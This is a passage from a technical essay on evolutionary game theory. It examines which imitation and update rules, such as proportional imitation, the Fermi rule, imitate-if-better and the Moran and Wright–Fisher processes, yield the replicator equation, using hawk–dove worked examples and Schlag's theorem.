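with a stable mix at about 23% shovellers. The expected payoffs here are curved functions of x. This does no harm, because the proof requires only that the copying probability be linear in the payoff gap.

Fontanari gives the majority vote as an example of a game where the choice between expected and realised payoffs matters. He writes that its players have identical mean payoffs but different single-game payoffs. When the means are identical, the replicator equation gives dx/dt = 0. Players who use the proportional imitation rule with mean payoffs would never switch, so the population would stay where it started. Players who compare single-game payoffs do switch, equally often in both directions, so the share of each opinion wanders at random until one takes over. The equation still gives the correct average change, which is zero.

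Two strategies can have equal mean payoffs at every mix or only at some, depending on the game. Suppose a player earns 1 for holding the majority opinion in a random group of three, and 0 otherwise. If a share x holds opinion A, an A-player is in the majority with probability 1 − (1 − x)², and a B-player with probability 1 − x². The difference is 2x − 1, which is zero only at an even split. From any other starting point, the replicator equation leads to unanimity. At an even split, players who compare mean payoffs do not switch, but players who compare results from one game change the balance in about 9% of steps, after which the larger group tends to grow. The means agree at every mix if, for example, A always pays 1 and B pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, whoever the opponent is.

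### If the two players have just met each other

In Fontanari's model, the focal player and the model player have almost certainly not played each other, because each drew an opponent from the whole population. Imitation in real life is often different, because the earnings easiest to see are those of the last opponent.

Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, compare the two cases for a linear rule. If each player averages over k randomly drawn partners, the equation is the same for every k. Fewer partners make the payoffs of players with the same strategy more varied, but in an infinite population this has no effect. If instead the two players who compare payoffs always play each other, and only the remaining k − 1 partners are random, the payoff gap becomes

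[(k − 1)(π_A − π_B) + (b − c)]/k.

For k = 1 only b − c remains. In the hawk–dove game this is 2, so the hawk share rises at every mix until no doves are left. The same happens with two partners. With three partners the population settles at two thirds hawks, with five at one half, and with 21 at about 37%. Hawks have this advantage because a dove always compares payoffs with a hawk it has just lost to, however badly hawks do against each other.

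Hauert and Miękisz tested both versions by simulating the two-player snowdrift game, which is the hawk–dove game with cooperators as doves. With 10,000 players, four partners each and weak selection, the shares of cooperators matched the two formulas. When the compared players also played each other, cooperators died out once the cost of shovelling was high enough, although the replicator equation gives a stable mix at any cost below the benefit.

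The meeting matters only if it biases the average payoffs. Correlation between the two payoffs can be harmless. For example, suppose the focal dove and the model hawk have both played the same randomly drawn third player. The hawk's payoff minus the dove's is then −2 if that player is a hawk and 1 if it is a dove, which averages −2x + (1 − x) = 1 − 3x, the same gap as before.

### How many games between updates?

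Roca and colleagues varied the number of games played before each reproduction, though in a Moran process rather than pairwise imitation. In their model, s randomly chosen pairs play one after another. A player then reproduces with probability proportional to its total payoff, its offspring replaces a random player, and all payoffs return to zero. Most players may not have played at all when someone reproduces.

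One of their games, the Harmony game, has payoffs a = 1, b = 0.25, c = 0.75 and d = 0.01, where A means cooperating. Cooperators earn more than defectors against either opponent, so under the replicator equation they always take over. With s = 1, however, defectors take over from almost any starting point. Cooperators have a good chance only if all but two or three players already cooperate. This happens with 10, 100 and 1,000 players, and the effect is stronger in larger populations.

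With s = 1, only the two players who have just met can reproduce. If both use the same strategy, their payoffs don't matter. If they differ, the cooperator reproduces with probability 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75), or one in four. Working out the expected change per step in the number of A-players gives, for a large population,

x(1 − x)(b − c)/(b + c).

Apart from the constant, this is the equation Hauert and Miękisz obtain for k = 1. Both models favour whichever strategy earns more when the two meet, because the players being compared have just played each other.

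Playing more games between updates removes the effect surprisingly quickly. In the Harmony game, the outcome switches at two or three games, and from ten games on it is practically the same as under the replicator equation, whatever the population size. Ten games involve at most 20 players, so in a population of 1,000 the process can follow the equation long before each player has met a representative sample of opponents. A stag hunt with payoffs a = 1, b = 0.01, c = 0.8 and d = 0.2, in which each strategy is the best reply to itself, needs about 100 games. Under the replicator equation, cooperation wins this game if its starting share is above 49%. With fewer games, that threshold rises towards 100%.

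In one snowdrift game, the replicator equation gives a stable mix with 19% cooperators. With one game per update (s = 1), that mix disappears and defectors take over in a time proportional to the population size N. With many games per update, the share of cooperators fluctuates around 19% for a time that grows exponentially with N.

Roca and colleagues also gave every player a baseline fitness, to check that the results don't come only from idle players being unable to reproduce, and they report the same qualitative pattern. This holds for a small baseline, but a large one makes the chance of reproducing almost linear in payoffs, which should restore the direction given by the replicator equation. For the Harmony game with s = 1 and a total baseline of 10, the model's formulas imply that cooperators are more likely to increase than decrease at every mix. The reversal therefore comes from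 how the Moran process turns a single game into a chance of reproducing, and it doesn't show that players need many games before they imitate.

### Why strong selection makes a difference

Woelfing and Traulsen (2009), in *Stochastic sampling of interaction partners versus deterministic payoff assignment*, studied a model in which each payoff comes from a single interaction. They proved that under weak selection this model is identical to the usual one, in which everyone interacts with the whole population. Under strong selection, the probabilities of fixation, the takeover of the whole population by one strategy, differ. McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019), in *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, likewise show that fixed payoffs can replace random ones when selection is weak. This works because payoffs then change the probability of copying only slightly, and any smooth copying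 rule is nearly linear over a short enough range. When the rule is noticeably curved, averaging the copying probability over many random payoffs no longer gives the same result as applying the rule to the average payoffs.

Players who compare payoffs from only one round can cooperate much less than players who compare expected payoffs. Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, simulated repeated games in which players can pay a cost to give their partner a larger benefit. Players imitated each other by the Fermi rule, in which the probability of copying is an S-shaped function of the payoff difference. The players compared either expected payoffs or only payoffs from the last round. When the benefit was three times the cost, they cooperated 52% of the time with expected payoffs and 37% with last-round payoffs. When the benefit was ten times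 the cost, they cooperated 98% and 51% of the time, respectively.

Suppose cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 10, and a population consists of generous players, who always answer cooperation with cooperation and forgive a defection with probability 0.7. They earn 9 per round from each other. A lone defector earns 10 when its partner has just forgiven it and 0 otherwise, an average of 7 in a long game. If players compare only last-round payoffs, the defector is ahead 70% of the time, though only by 1. Under very strong selection the size of the lead doesn't matter, so the defector is more likely to spread than to disappear. Cooperation then resists defectors only if players forgive less than half of all defections, whereas the limit is 90% if they compare expected payoffs.

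With the proportional imitation rule, the defector's small leads would count for 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and its large deficits for 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. Generous players would be safe, and the limit would again be 90%. So a linear rule needs only the last round's payoff. Glynatsi and colleagues note that the payoff in the last round of a game that ends at random is an unbiased estimate of the expected payoff per round. In their simulations, last-round payoffs and expected payoffs led to similar cooperation rates when selection was weak. When players remembered two or three payoffs, cooperation was close to the level for expected payoffs even under stronger selection.

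### Payoffs from an old game

Fontanari's averaging step also assumes that players have not already acted on their payoffs, because only then is the average payoff among hawks π_A. Suppose instead that players remember the result of their last game until they play again. Injured hawks tend to copy doves, while hawks who won 2 never switch, because nobody has earned more. The remaining hawks are then disproportionately winners, so their remembered payoffs overstate what a hawk can expect. The same sorting happens among doves, but it is much weaker because their payoffs differ by only 1.

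The size of this bias depends on how often people play. Let a player who switches strategy play one game immediately, and let everybody also play new games at random moments. Each player remembers only the latest result and follows the proportional imitation rule. In a large population, the hawk share then settles at the following levels:

| New games per player in one unit of time | Hawk share at rest |
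|---|---|
| a new game before every comparison | 33% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 70% |
| none, except after a switch | 100% |

In the third row, each player plays about as often as it is the focal player. At 45% hawks, the remembered payoffs of hawks and doves both average 0.57, so imitation no longer changes the shares, even though the true expected payoffs are 0.20 for hawks and 0.55 for doves. The positive-part identity still holds, but for the average remembered payoffs rather than π_A and π_B. The bias disappears if the focal player and the model player each play one new game against a random opponent before they compare payoffs.

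Old information can also cause trouble without any such sorting. Aydogmus and Kang (2023), in *Deterministic Approximation of a Stochastic Imitation Dynamics with Memory*, let players compute expected payoffs from an earlier population state, either the state at one past moment or a weighted average of recent states. As N grows, the process approaches a delayed replicator equation. With a delay of τ, the hawk–dove example becomes

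dx/dt = (1/3) x(1 − x)(1 − 3x(t − τ)),

where x(t − τ) is the hawk share τ units of time ago. The stable mix is still at one third, but the population can now overshoot it, because doves go on copying hawks for a while after hawks have lost their advantage. The result by Aydogmus and Kang implies that the mix is stable only if τ is below 9π/4, about 7.1 units of time, during which each player revises about seven times. Just above this delay, the hawk share swings back and forth with a period of about 28 units. Its long-run average is still one third.

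Their simulations used a hawk–dove game with different payoffs, the same mix of one third and a critical delay of 4.71. The population settled down with a delay of 4 but kept oscillating with a delay of 5. The simulated paths lay closer to the equation's solution with 10,000 players than with 1,000.

Adding up all past payoffs changes the equation more radically. *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2014) derives a second-order replicator equation for this case, in which the current payoff gap determines how fast the growth rate changes rather than the growth rate itself. Without random shocks, a hawk–dove population under this equation never settles. When the hawk share reaches one third from below, hawks still have the larger accumulated payoff, so their share keeps rising. It starts to fall only after doves have made up the difference, and then it overshoots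 in the other direction.

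## Which imitation rules lead to the replicator equation, and which do not?

The proportional imitation rule and the 2005 rule of Traulsen and colleagues produce very different numbers of switches and still lead to the same equation, because the difference between two copying probabilities is the same under both. Let q(u, v) be the probability that a focal player who earned u copies a model player who uses the other strategy and earned v. In a large population whose players compare expected payoffs, the number of hawks rises in a given step with probability x(1 − x) q(π_B, π_A) and falls with probability x(1 − x) q(π_A, π_B). The hawk share therefore changes at the rate

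x(1 − x)[q(π_B, π_A) − q(π_A, π_B)].

This is the replicator equation, up to a constant factor, if

q(u, v) − q(v, u) = κ(v − u)

for some constant κ > 0 and all payoffs u and v. In other words, the probability that a dove copies a hawk, minus the probability that the hawk would copy the dove, must be proportional to the payoff gap. The condition also covers realised payoffs, since the average of a linear function is the function of the average.

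Any rule that meets the condition has the form q(u, v) = κ(v − u)/2 + s(u, v), where s(u, v) = s(v, u). The symmetric term s can be almost anything that keeps q between 0 and 1. It cancels in the difference q(u, v) − q(v, u), so it affects the number of switches and hence the demographic noise, but not the expected change.

A rule can meet the condition without comparing payoffs. Let m be the lowest possible payoff and M the highest, so that m = −2 and M = 2 in the hawk–dove game. Players who imitate success copy a model player who earned v with probability (v − m)/(M − m), whatever they earned themselves. Players driven by dissatisfaction with their own payoff u copy with probability (M − u)/(M − m), whatever the model player earned. *Mean Dynamics* derives the replicator equation for both rules, with expected and with realised payoffs. The table compares four rules at 20% hawks, where hawks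 earn 1.2 and doves 0.8, using expected payoffs and Δ = M − m = 4.

| Rule | Dove copies hawk | Hawk copies dove | Difference | Steps with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| proportional imitation | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.6% |
| 2005 rule with w = 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 16% |
| model player's success only | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 24% |
| own dissatisfaction only | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 8% |

### Schlag's theorem

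Schlag showed in the 1996 working paper that a cautious imitator would want linearity. In his model, a player repeatedly chooses among a few options. Each option pays a random amount between m and M, drawn from a fixed distribution that the player doesn't know. After each round, the player sees their own payoff, plus the option and payoff of one other player, and forgets all earlier rounds. Any two players are equally likely to observe each other.

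The player joins the population by replacing a random member and starts with that member's option. Schlag calls a rule improving if the player's expected payoff in the next round is never lower than in the current one, whatever the payoff distributions and the others' behavior. "Never switch" is trivially improving, and so is "always copy", because a switch from one option to another is as likely as the reverse.

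Schlag's theorem states that a rule is improving exactly when its followers switch only to options they have observed and their copying probabilities satisfy

q(u, v) − q(v, u) = κ(v − u), with 0 ≤ κ ≤ 1/(M − m).

The constant κ may differ between pairs of options, but not between payoffs.

The proof first shows that players must switch only to options they have observed. If they sometimes switch to an unobserved option, there is an environment in which the observed options all pay the same and the unobserved one always pays a lower amount, m, so these players lose by switching.

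The next step is to look at two options, 1 and 2. Players observe each other symmetrically, so the expected gain from switching between these options is proportional to

[P(1→2) − P(2→1)] × (π_2 − π_1),

where P(1→2) is the probability that a player of option 1 who observes a player of option 2 switches. This product must never be negative. Players must therefore leave the worse option for the better one at least as often as they go the other way, although they see only single payoffs and not the averages.

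Now write g(u, v) for q(u, v) − q(v, u). Let option 1 always pay u, and let option 2 pay a lower amount v with probability λ and a higher amount v′ otherwise. The net movement towards option 2 is

λ g(u, v) + (1 − λ) g(u, v′),

which is a straight line in λ. Option 2 has the higher average when λ is below λ* = (v′ − u)/(v′ − v), and the lower average when λ is above it. The line therefore can't be negative before λ* or positive after it, so it must be zero at λ*. Substituting λ* gives

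g(u, v)/(v − u) = g(u, v′)/(v′ − u).

Net copying per unit of payoff gap is thus the same for every loss and every gain relative to u. Repeating the argument with the two options exchanged rules out any dependence on u, so net copying equals κ(v − u). The upper limit on κ follows because no probability can exceed 1. If payoffs had no known bounds, κ would have to be zero, and no improving rule would ever raise expected payoffs.

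Without linearity, imitation can spread the worse option. Suppose that option 1 always pays −1, while option 2 pays 2 with probability 0.4 and −2 with probability 0.6, for an average of −0.4. Players who copy anybody who did better switch from option 1 to option 2 with probability 0.4 when they observe it, and back with probability 0.6, so a large population ends up with option 1, the worse option. The proportional imitation rule also weights each switch by the size of the payoff lead, which is 3 when option 2 does better and 1 when option 1 does. With Δ = 4, the switching probabilities become 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.30 and 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15, so the better option spreads.

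Many improving rules remain, including all four in the table. The expected gain from a pair of options is proportional to κ(π_2 − π_1)², so the best rules have the largest possible κ, 1/(M − m), as all four in the table do. Schlag singles out proportional imitation because it is the only one of the best rules under which nobody ever copies a worse performer. It also leads to the fewest switches and makes the population's average payoff in the next round least variable. But if players can't see what others earn, copying from dissatisfaction is the only best rule, as Schlag already noted in 1994.

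### Does the theorem justify the rule for real imitators?

The theorem gives a good reason to use a linear rule when a player knows almost nothing, but a player who knows more can do better. Schlag points out that if players could see the expected payoffs of both options, the best rule would be to copy whenever the other option is better. If they knew everything about the population, they would choose the best reply to it. When a player observes two others instead of one, no single rule is best in every environment.

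In games, an option's payoffs also change as other players switch. Schlag assumes that a player ignores these changes and treats each round as a fixed set of options, so the guarantee holds only against the current mix. As the hawk share rises from 10% to one third, every switch raises the switcher's expected payoff at that moment, but the population's average payoff falls from 0.97 to 0.67.

All players must also face the same payoffs. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) notes that when players differ, copying someone who earns more can make the imitator worse off. Suppose a strong animal wins every fight, so it earns 2 per contest as a hawk. A weak animal that loses every fight would earn 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 as a hawk in a population with 20% hawks. As a dove it earns 0.8, so it would halve its payoff by copying the strong one.

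There is little evidence on how people actually imitate. Schlag reports that in laboratory games run by Marcin Malawski, over 30% of participants switched to options other than the one they had just observed, which no improving rule allows. An informal second look at the data found that payoff differences did influence switching. Schlag also mentions an evolutionary argument that players who follow a rule that isn't improving will drift towards the worse option in some environment, where a few players who stick to the better option will earn more. This makes linear rules plausible where people have long faced many different and unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't establish that people copy in proportion to payoff gaps.

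### The Fermi rule and imitate-if-better

Many models instead use the Fermi rule, under which the focal player copies with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff gap)). If the gap is zero, the player tosses a coin. As β grows, the curve gets steeper, until players always copy a better performer and never a worse one. If players compare expected payoffs, subtracting the two copying probabilities gives

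1/(1 + e^(−βz)) − 1/(1 + e^(βz)) = (e^(βz) − 1)/(e^(βz) + 1) = tanh(βz/2),

where z = π_A − π_B. The function tanh is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1 for large gaps. The deterministic limit is

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(β(π_A − π_B)/2),

which *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics* (2010) calls a nonlinear replicator equation. Since tanh(βz/2) always has the same sign as z, the hawk share rises and falls in the same places as before, and one third is still the stable mix. Only the speed changes, and no rescaling by a constant can undo this. With β = 10, tanh is 0.998 at 10% hawks and 0.46 at 30%, so the population moves at nearly full speed until it is close to the stable mix.

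"Imitate if better" is the extreme case, in which the focal player copies whenever the model player did better, however slightly. With expected payoffs, the hawk share x follows dx/dt = x(1 − x) below one third and dx/dt = −x(1 − x) above it, so the rate jumps from +0.22 to −0.22 at the rest point. The hawk share goes from 10% to one third in ln 4.5 ≈ 1.5 units of time and stops there, whereas under the replicator equation it approaches one third but never reaches it. Players who know only who did better, and not by how much, can't avoid such jumps. *Evolution of Behavioral Rules via Context-based Imitation* (2023) shows that an improving rule based only on rankings must take the form of imitate-if-better. The paper's meaning of "improving" is related to Schlag's, but it concerns performance levels rather than single random payoffs.

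With three or more strategies, a nonlinear rule can change the path as well as the speed, even when players compare expected payoffs. Under the Fermi rule, the share of strategy k follows

dx_k/dt = x_k × Σ_j x_j tanh(β(π_k − π_j)/2).

The distortion depends on the payoff gap, which differs between pairs of strategies, so no single rescaling of time turns this into the replicator equation. In the game with hawks, doves and bourgeois players, for example, shares of 24%, 56% and 20% give payoffs of 0.64, 0.66 and 0.80, with an average of 0.683. Doves earn less than the average, so their share falls under the replicator equation, at a rate of 0.013 before division by Δ. Under imitate-if-better, their share rises at a rate of 0.022, because they gain from the 24% who earn slightly less and lose only to the 20% who earn much more. The same reversal occurs under the Fermi rule once β exceeds about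 120.

Update rules can also differ in how the population approaches a rest point. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) studies a three-strategy model in which, for one parameter value, the population moves directly to the mixed rest point under the Moran process but spirals into it under pairwise comparison rules.

### Realised payoffs move the rest point

If players see the result of a single game, a nonlinear rule can change the outcome even with two strategies. A hawk who has just met a dove has earned 2, more than any dove. A hawk who has just met another hawk has earned −2, less than any dove. Under imitate-if-better, a dove therefore copies a hawk with probability 1 − x, and a hawk copies a dove with probability x. This gives

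dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x),

so the stable mix is one half instead of one third. There, hawks earn 0 and doves earn 0.5 on average, but nothing changes because hawks are ahead in exactly half of all comparisons. Hawks who lose fall behind by 2 or 3, and hawks who win are ahead by only 1 or 2. Imitators who look only at who did better miss this asymmetry.

*Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (Loginov, 2019) analyzes the imitate-if-better rule for every two-strategy game. Under this rule, only the order of the four payoffs matters. When each strategy is the best reply to the other, one of the two always has a stable share of 1/2, 0.618 or 0.707. If two hawks who met earned −200 each instead of −2, the replicator equation would put the stable mix at 0.5% hawks, but under imitate-if-better it would stay at 50%.

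In games where each strategy is the best reply to itself, the share above which a strategy spreads shifts instead. In Loginov's example, A earns 10 against A and 0 against B, while B always earns 3. A earns more than B on average when its share is above 30%, but it spreads only above 50%. At 40%, A averages 4 and B earns 3, but A still loses players because most A-players have just earned nothing.

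Under the Fermi rule, the rest point depends on β. Four combinations of payoffs are possible, and the gaps are −2, −3, 2 and 1, as before. Writing h(z) for tanh(βz/2), the hawk share stops changing when

−x² h(2) + x(1 − x)[h(2) − h(3)] + (1 − x)² h(1) = 0.

| β | Hawk share at rest |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 33.5% |
| 0.5 | 36.1% |
| 1 | 40.8% |
| 2 | 46.6% |
| 5 | 49.8% |
| very large | 50.0% |

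Multiplying all payoffs by 5 has the same effect as multiplying β by 5. Changing the payoff units while keeping β at 1 can therefore move the stable mix from 40.8% to 49.8% hawks. Under the replicator equation, changing the units affects only how fast the mix changes.

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts, the replicator equation leads to equal shares of the three strategies. Loginov proves that under imitate-if-better the shares instead circle around the equal mix forever, whatever the sizes of wins and losses, as long as these are the same for all three strategies.

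Strategies that the replicator equation eliminates can also survive under imitate-if-better. In another of Loginov's games, a safe strategy always earns a fixed amount, say 2, and there are two risky strategies. The first risky strategy earns 4 against the second and 1 otherwise, while the second earns 1 against itself and 4 otherwise. An even mix of the two earns 2.5 on average against any opponent, so the safe strategy dies out under the replicator equation. Under imitate-if-better, it appears to survive from any starting mix. When half the population uses the second risky strategy, a safe player earns more than a risky one exactly as often as less.

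### When a nonlinear rule still gives the replicator equation

For the replicator equation to hold, only the difference between the two copying probabilities has to be linear in the payoff difference. The copying probability can be nonlinear, as it is in the proportional imitation rule, where it is zero for every negative payoff difference. This qualifies Fontanari's statement that the replicator equation does not describe the infinite population if the copying rule is a nonlinear function of the payoff difference, as the Fermi rule is.

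The second qualification is that a nonlinear difference can still give the replicator equation in particular games. Let h(z) be the difference for a payoff gap z. With realised payoffs, the hawk share follows the replicator equation at every mix if and only if

- h(a − c) = κ(a − c),
- h(b − d) = κ(b − d), and
- h(a − d) + h(b − c) = κ(a − d + b − c).

These conditions test h only at the gaps that the game can produce. Suppose that injury in the hawk–dove game is milder, so that two hawks earn −1 each on average instead of −2. The gaps are then −1 and 1 in the first two conditions, and −2 and 2 in the third. Because h(−z) = −h(z), the third condition reads 0 = 0, and the other two both say κ = h(1). Under the Fermi rule, or under imitate-if-better, the hawk share now follows

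dx/dt = h(1) x(1 − x)(1 − 2x),

which is exactly the replicator equation with a constant factor. The original payoffs fail because gaps of −2 and 1 would need the same slope. Loginov gives a similar example, with payoffs 4, 1, 3 and 2, and proves that imitate-if-better always leads to the replicator equation if a game has only two different payoffs, such as win and lose. The gap is then always zero or the same size, so h has nothing to bend. The same argument covers the Fermi rule.

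Fontanari's remark therefore holds for rules that must work for every game, and for some single games, such as the original hawk–dove game under the Fermi rule. It fails for other games, such as those with win-or-lose payoffs under the Fermi rule, where a modeller can use the replicator equation without approximation.

### Weak selection makes smooth rules linear

Over a short enough range, any smooth curve is nearly a straight line. Let a player copy with probability g(βz), where z is the payoff gap and g is smooth. For small β,

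g(βz) ≈ g(0) + g′(0)βz,

and subtracting g(−βz) leaves 2g′(0)βz. The constant g(0) cancels, as does the term in β², so the remaining error is of order β³. The population then follows

dx/dt ≈ 2g′(0)β x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B).

For the Fermi rule, g(0) = 1/2 and g′(0) = 1/4, so the copying probability is about 1/2 + βz/4 for small βz, an expansion that *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* also uses. This linear form is the 2005 rule with w/Δ = β/2, a limit that *Drift reversal in asymmetric coevolutionary conflicts* (2007) also notes. The largest payoff gap in the hawk–dove game is 3. At that gap, with β = 0.1, the probabilities of copying in the two directions differ by 0.149, and the linear form gives 0.150. With β = 1, they differ by 0.905, and the linear form gives 1.5. This is why the rest points in the table start close to one third and then move away.

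Selection has to be weak relative to the payoffs that players actually compare. The expected payoffs of hawks and doves never differ by more than 2, and this difference shrinks to zero as the population approaches the stable mix, but differences between realised payoffs don't shrink.

In *Universality of weak selection*, Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010) expanded the probability that a single newcomer's strategy takes over a finite population in powers of β, for weak selection. For games with two strategies, all smooth pairwise rules with g(0) > 0 and g′(0) > 0 agree up to the second power of β, once β has been rescaled by 2g′(0)/g(0), and begin to differ in the third.

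The weak-selection derivation requires g′(0) to be positive. Wu and colleagues give the counterexample 1/(1 + exp(−z³)), whose curve is flat at zero. When the payoff gap z is multiplied by a small β, the difference between copying probabilities is about β³z³/2, so it stays cubic in the gap however small β is. For hawks and doves who compare realised payoffs, the stable mix under this rule tends to 4.9% hawks as selection weakens, because a hawk's deficit of 3 counts 27 times as much as a lead of 1. Imitate-if-better has no derivative at zero, so weak selection can't make it linear. The proportional imitation rule has a corner at zero, so the expansion doesn't cover it either, but the difference between its copying probabilities is already exactly linear in the gap.

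The replicator equation doesn't follow when players compute the best reply, or when they use introspection, comparing their payoff with what another strategy would earn them. A textbook chapter, *Learning and Evolutionary Dynamics*, extends the weak-selection result to both cases, but the equation's factor x(1 − x) comes from imitation, in which players switch only to a strategy used by somebody they meet. Under introspection, a dove considers playing hawk even if there are no hawks. With β close to zero, half of those who consider a switch make it, so the share x of hawks follows dx/dt ≈ (1 − x)/2 − x/2, and the population goes to an even split whatever the payoffs.

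Weak selection also makes it easier for noise to outweigh payoffs, as a small w does in the 2005 rule, so a population must be larger for the equation to describe it. Results for weak selection need not hold under stronger selection. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that the ranking of strategies by how common they are can change as selection gets stronger.

### The Moran process and the adjusted replicator equation

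In the Moran process, a player's chance of reproducing is proportional to fitness, which Traulsen and colleagues define as f = 1 − w + wπ. The 1 − w is a baseline that doesn't depend on the game. For the number of hawks to rise, a hawk must reproduce and its offspring must replace a dove, and the reverse for it to fall:

T⁺ = x f_A/f̄ × (1 − x)

T⁻ = (1 − x) f_B/f̄ × x.

Here f̄ = 1 − w + wπ̄ is the average fitness. Subtracting gives x(1 − x)(f_A − f_B)/f̄, and since f_A − f_B = w(π_A − π_B), the deterministic limit is

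dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B)/(Γ + π̄), with Γ = (1 − w)/w.

This is the adjusted replicator equation, which Maynard Smith introduced in 1982. It divides the payoff gap by average fitness, so the same gap has more effect when average fitness is low.

For hawks and doves, w must be below 1/3, because otherwise a hawk among hawks would have zero or negative fitness. With w = 0.2, Γ is 4 and the equation becomes

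dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 3x)/(5 − 3x²).

The stable mix is still one third. The divisor is 4.97 at 10% hawks and 2.57 at 90%, so a population with many injured hawks changes almost twice as fast for the same payoff gap. Adding 5 to every payoff doesn't change the replicator equation, but here it changes the divisor to 10 − 3x² and slows the change in the mix. As w goes to 0, the baseline dominates, the divisor becomes nearly constant, and the two equations agree apart from a constant factor.

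Traulsen and colleagues compared the equations in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 1. They set w = 0.9 and added 0.5 to every payoff so that none was negative. Defectors then spread 1.5 times as fast under the adjusted equation as under the standard one when they are rare, and 2.7 times as fast when nearly everybody defects. Simulations with 200 players matched the adjusted equation under the Moran process and the standard equation under the 2005 rule.

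With more than two strategies, the adjusted equation is dx_k/dt = x_k(π_k − π̄)/(Γ + π̄). All strategies share one divisor, so the population passes through the same states in the same order as under the replicator equation, but at a varying speed. The Fermi rule, however, can change the path. In a game between two populations, each population has its own average fitness, so the divisors differ and even the Moran process can lead to a different outcome.

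No copying rule based only on payoff differences reproduces the Moran process's expected change in every game. Wu, Bauer and colleagues (2014) prove this in *When do microscopic assumptions determine the outcome in evolutionary game dynamics?*, using games whose payoffs are constant. If A always earns 2 and B always earns 1, and fitness equals payoff, A's advantage under the Moran process, (f_A − f_B)/f̄, falls from 1 to 1/2 as A spreads and average fitness f̄ rises. Under a copying rule based only on payoff differences, A's advantage stays the same as A spreads, because the payoff difference is always 1.

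They also found that if fitness is exp(βπ), the ratio T⁻/T⁺ is exp(−β(π_A − π_B)) under both the Moran process and the Fermi rule. This ratio determines how likely each strategy is to take over, so the two processes have the same takeover probabilities in every game and at every selection strength. Their speeds differ, though. When the population is evenly split between the two strategies, the expected change under the Moran process is twice that under the Fermi rule, and at other mixes the factor depends on the payoffs.

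## Does it matter whether players update one at a time?

The derivations so far let one player revise per step and make each step last 1/N of a unit of time. Players who revise late in a unit of time therefore respond to a population that earlier revisers have already changed. With both choices, the changes in the hawk share become smaller and more frequent as N grows, and in the limit the share follows a differential equation, in which its rate of change depends on its current value.

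Players can update one at a time without taking turns. In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, each player revises whenever their alarm clock rings, which happens at random times. If the clocks are independent and each rings once per unit of time on average, no two ring at the same instant, so revisions come about 1/N apart.

Revising together requires a shared calendar. Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024), in *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons*, mention companies that change their policies after yearly reports and therefore act at the same time. Every player then compares payoffs in the same old population state, and the hawk share jumps from one value to the next:

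x(next) = x + (1/Δ) x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B).

When all players update at once, the share of each strategy follows a difference equation, however large N is. Suppose that a million players, 20% of them hawks, all revise at once. The hawk share rises to 22.13%. Under the differential equation it reaches only 22.04% after one unit of time, because the payoff gap shrinks as hawks spread and late revisers respond to the smaller gap. A larger population reduces the noise around 22.13% but doesn't bring the expected share closer to 22.04%.

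### Everybody at once

Schlag proved a limit theorem for this case in 1994. His model has two populations of N players each, such as buyers and sellers, who play against each other. In every round, each player observes a random member of their own population, and all use one of the best improving rules, such as proportional imitation. For any number of rounds T, any tolerance and any small probability of failure, if N is large enough, the strategy shares after T rounds lie within the tolerance of the values from the difference equation, except with at most that probability. The same N works for every starting state.

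The proof begins with a single round. The variance of a strategy's share after one round is of order 1/N, so in a large population the share is probably close to its expected value, which the difference equation gives up to a factor of N/(N − 1). Because the equation is continuous, nearby states are still close one round later, so the argument can be repeated T times. Small errors can grow at each repetition, so the required population size depends on T, and the theorem covers only the short run.

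The limit in the theorem is the difference equation, although Schlag refers to the replicator dynamics in the paper's abstract. Schlag derives the differential equation from the difference equation in a separate step. If the constant multiplying the payoff gap is small, the two equations stay close over any fixed time interval.

One way to make this constant small is to let only a fraction θ of the players revise in each round. Schlag notes that the constant is then multiplied by θ:

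x(next) = x + (θ/Δ) x(1 − x)(π_A − π_B).

Each player now revises once every 1/θ rounds on average, so one unit of time is 1/θ rounds. Starting again from 20% hawks, the share after one unit is 22.13% if everybody revises in each round and 22.09% if half of them do, compared with 22.04% under the differential equation. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to θ, so *Mean Dynamics* lists a low revision probability, along with a large population, as a condition for using the equation. The chapter's simulations use θ = 0.05, so each round is one step of length 0.05 in the Euler method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. At θ = 1/N, one player revises per round on average.

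In the Wright–Fisher process from biology, a whole generation dies at once, and each member of the next generation draws a parent independently. *Replicator equations induced by microscopic processes in nonoverlapping population playing bimatrix games* (Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty, 2021) derives two difference equations from this process for games between two roles, such as owner and intruder. If parents are chosen in proportion to fitness, a strategy's share is multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness, which is the discrete counterpart of the adjusted replicator equation. If the choice of parent instead depends on a comparison between two random individuals, with the fitness gap divided by its largest possible value, the result is the difference equation for proportional imitation.

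However, the noise is larger than under imitation because everyone is replaced, not just those who switch. In a population of 10,000 with 20% hawks, the number of hawks after one generation has a standard deviation of about 42. If the same players instead all revise at once by proportional imitation with expected payoffs, the standard deviation is 14.

### Can the steps overshoot?

In a game in which hawks and doves coexist, the difference equation can be written as

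x(next) = x + s x(1 − x)(x* − x), with s = (b − d + c − a)/Δ,

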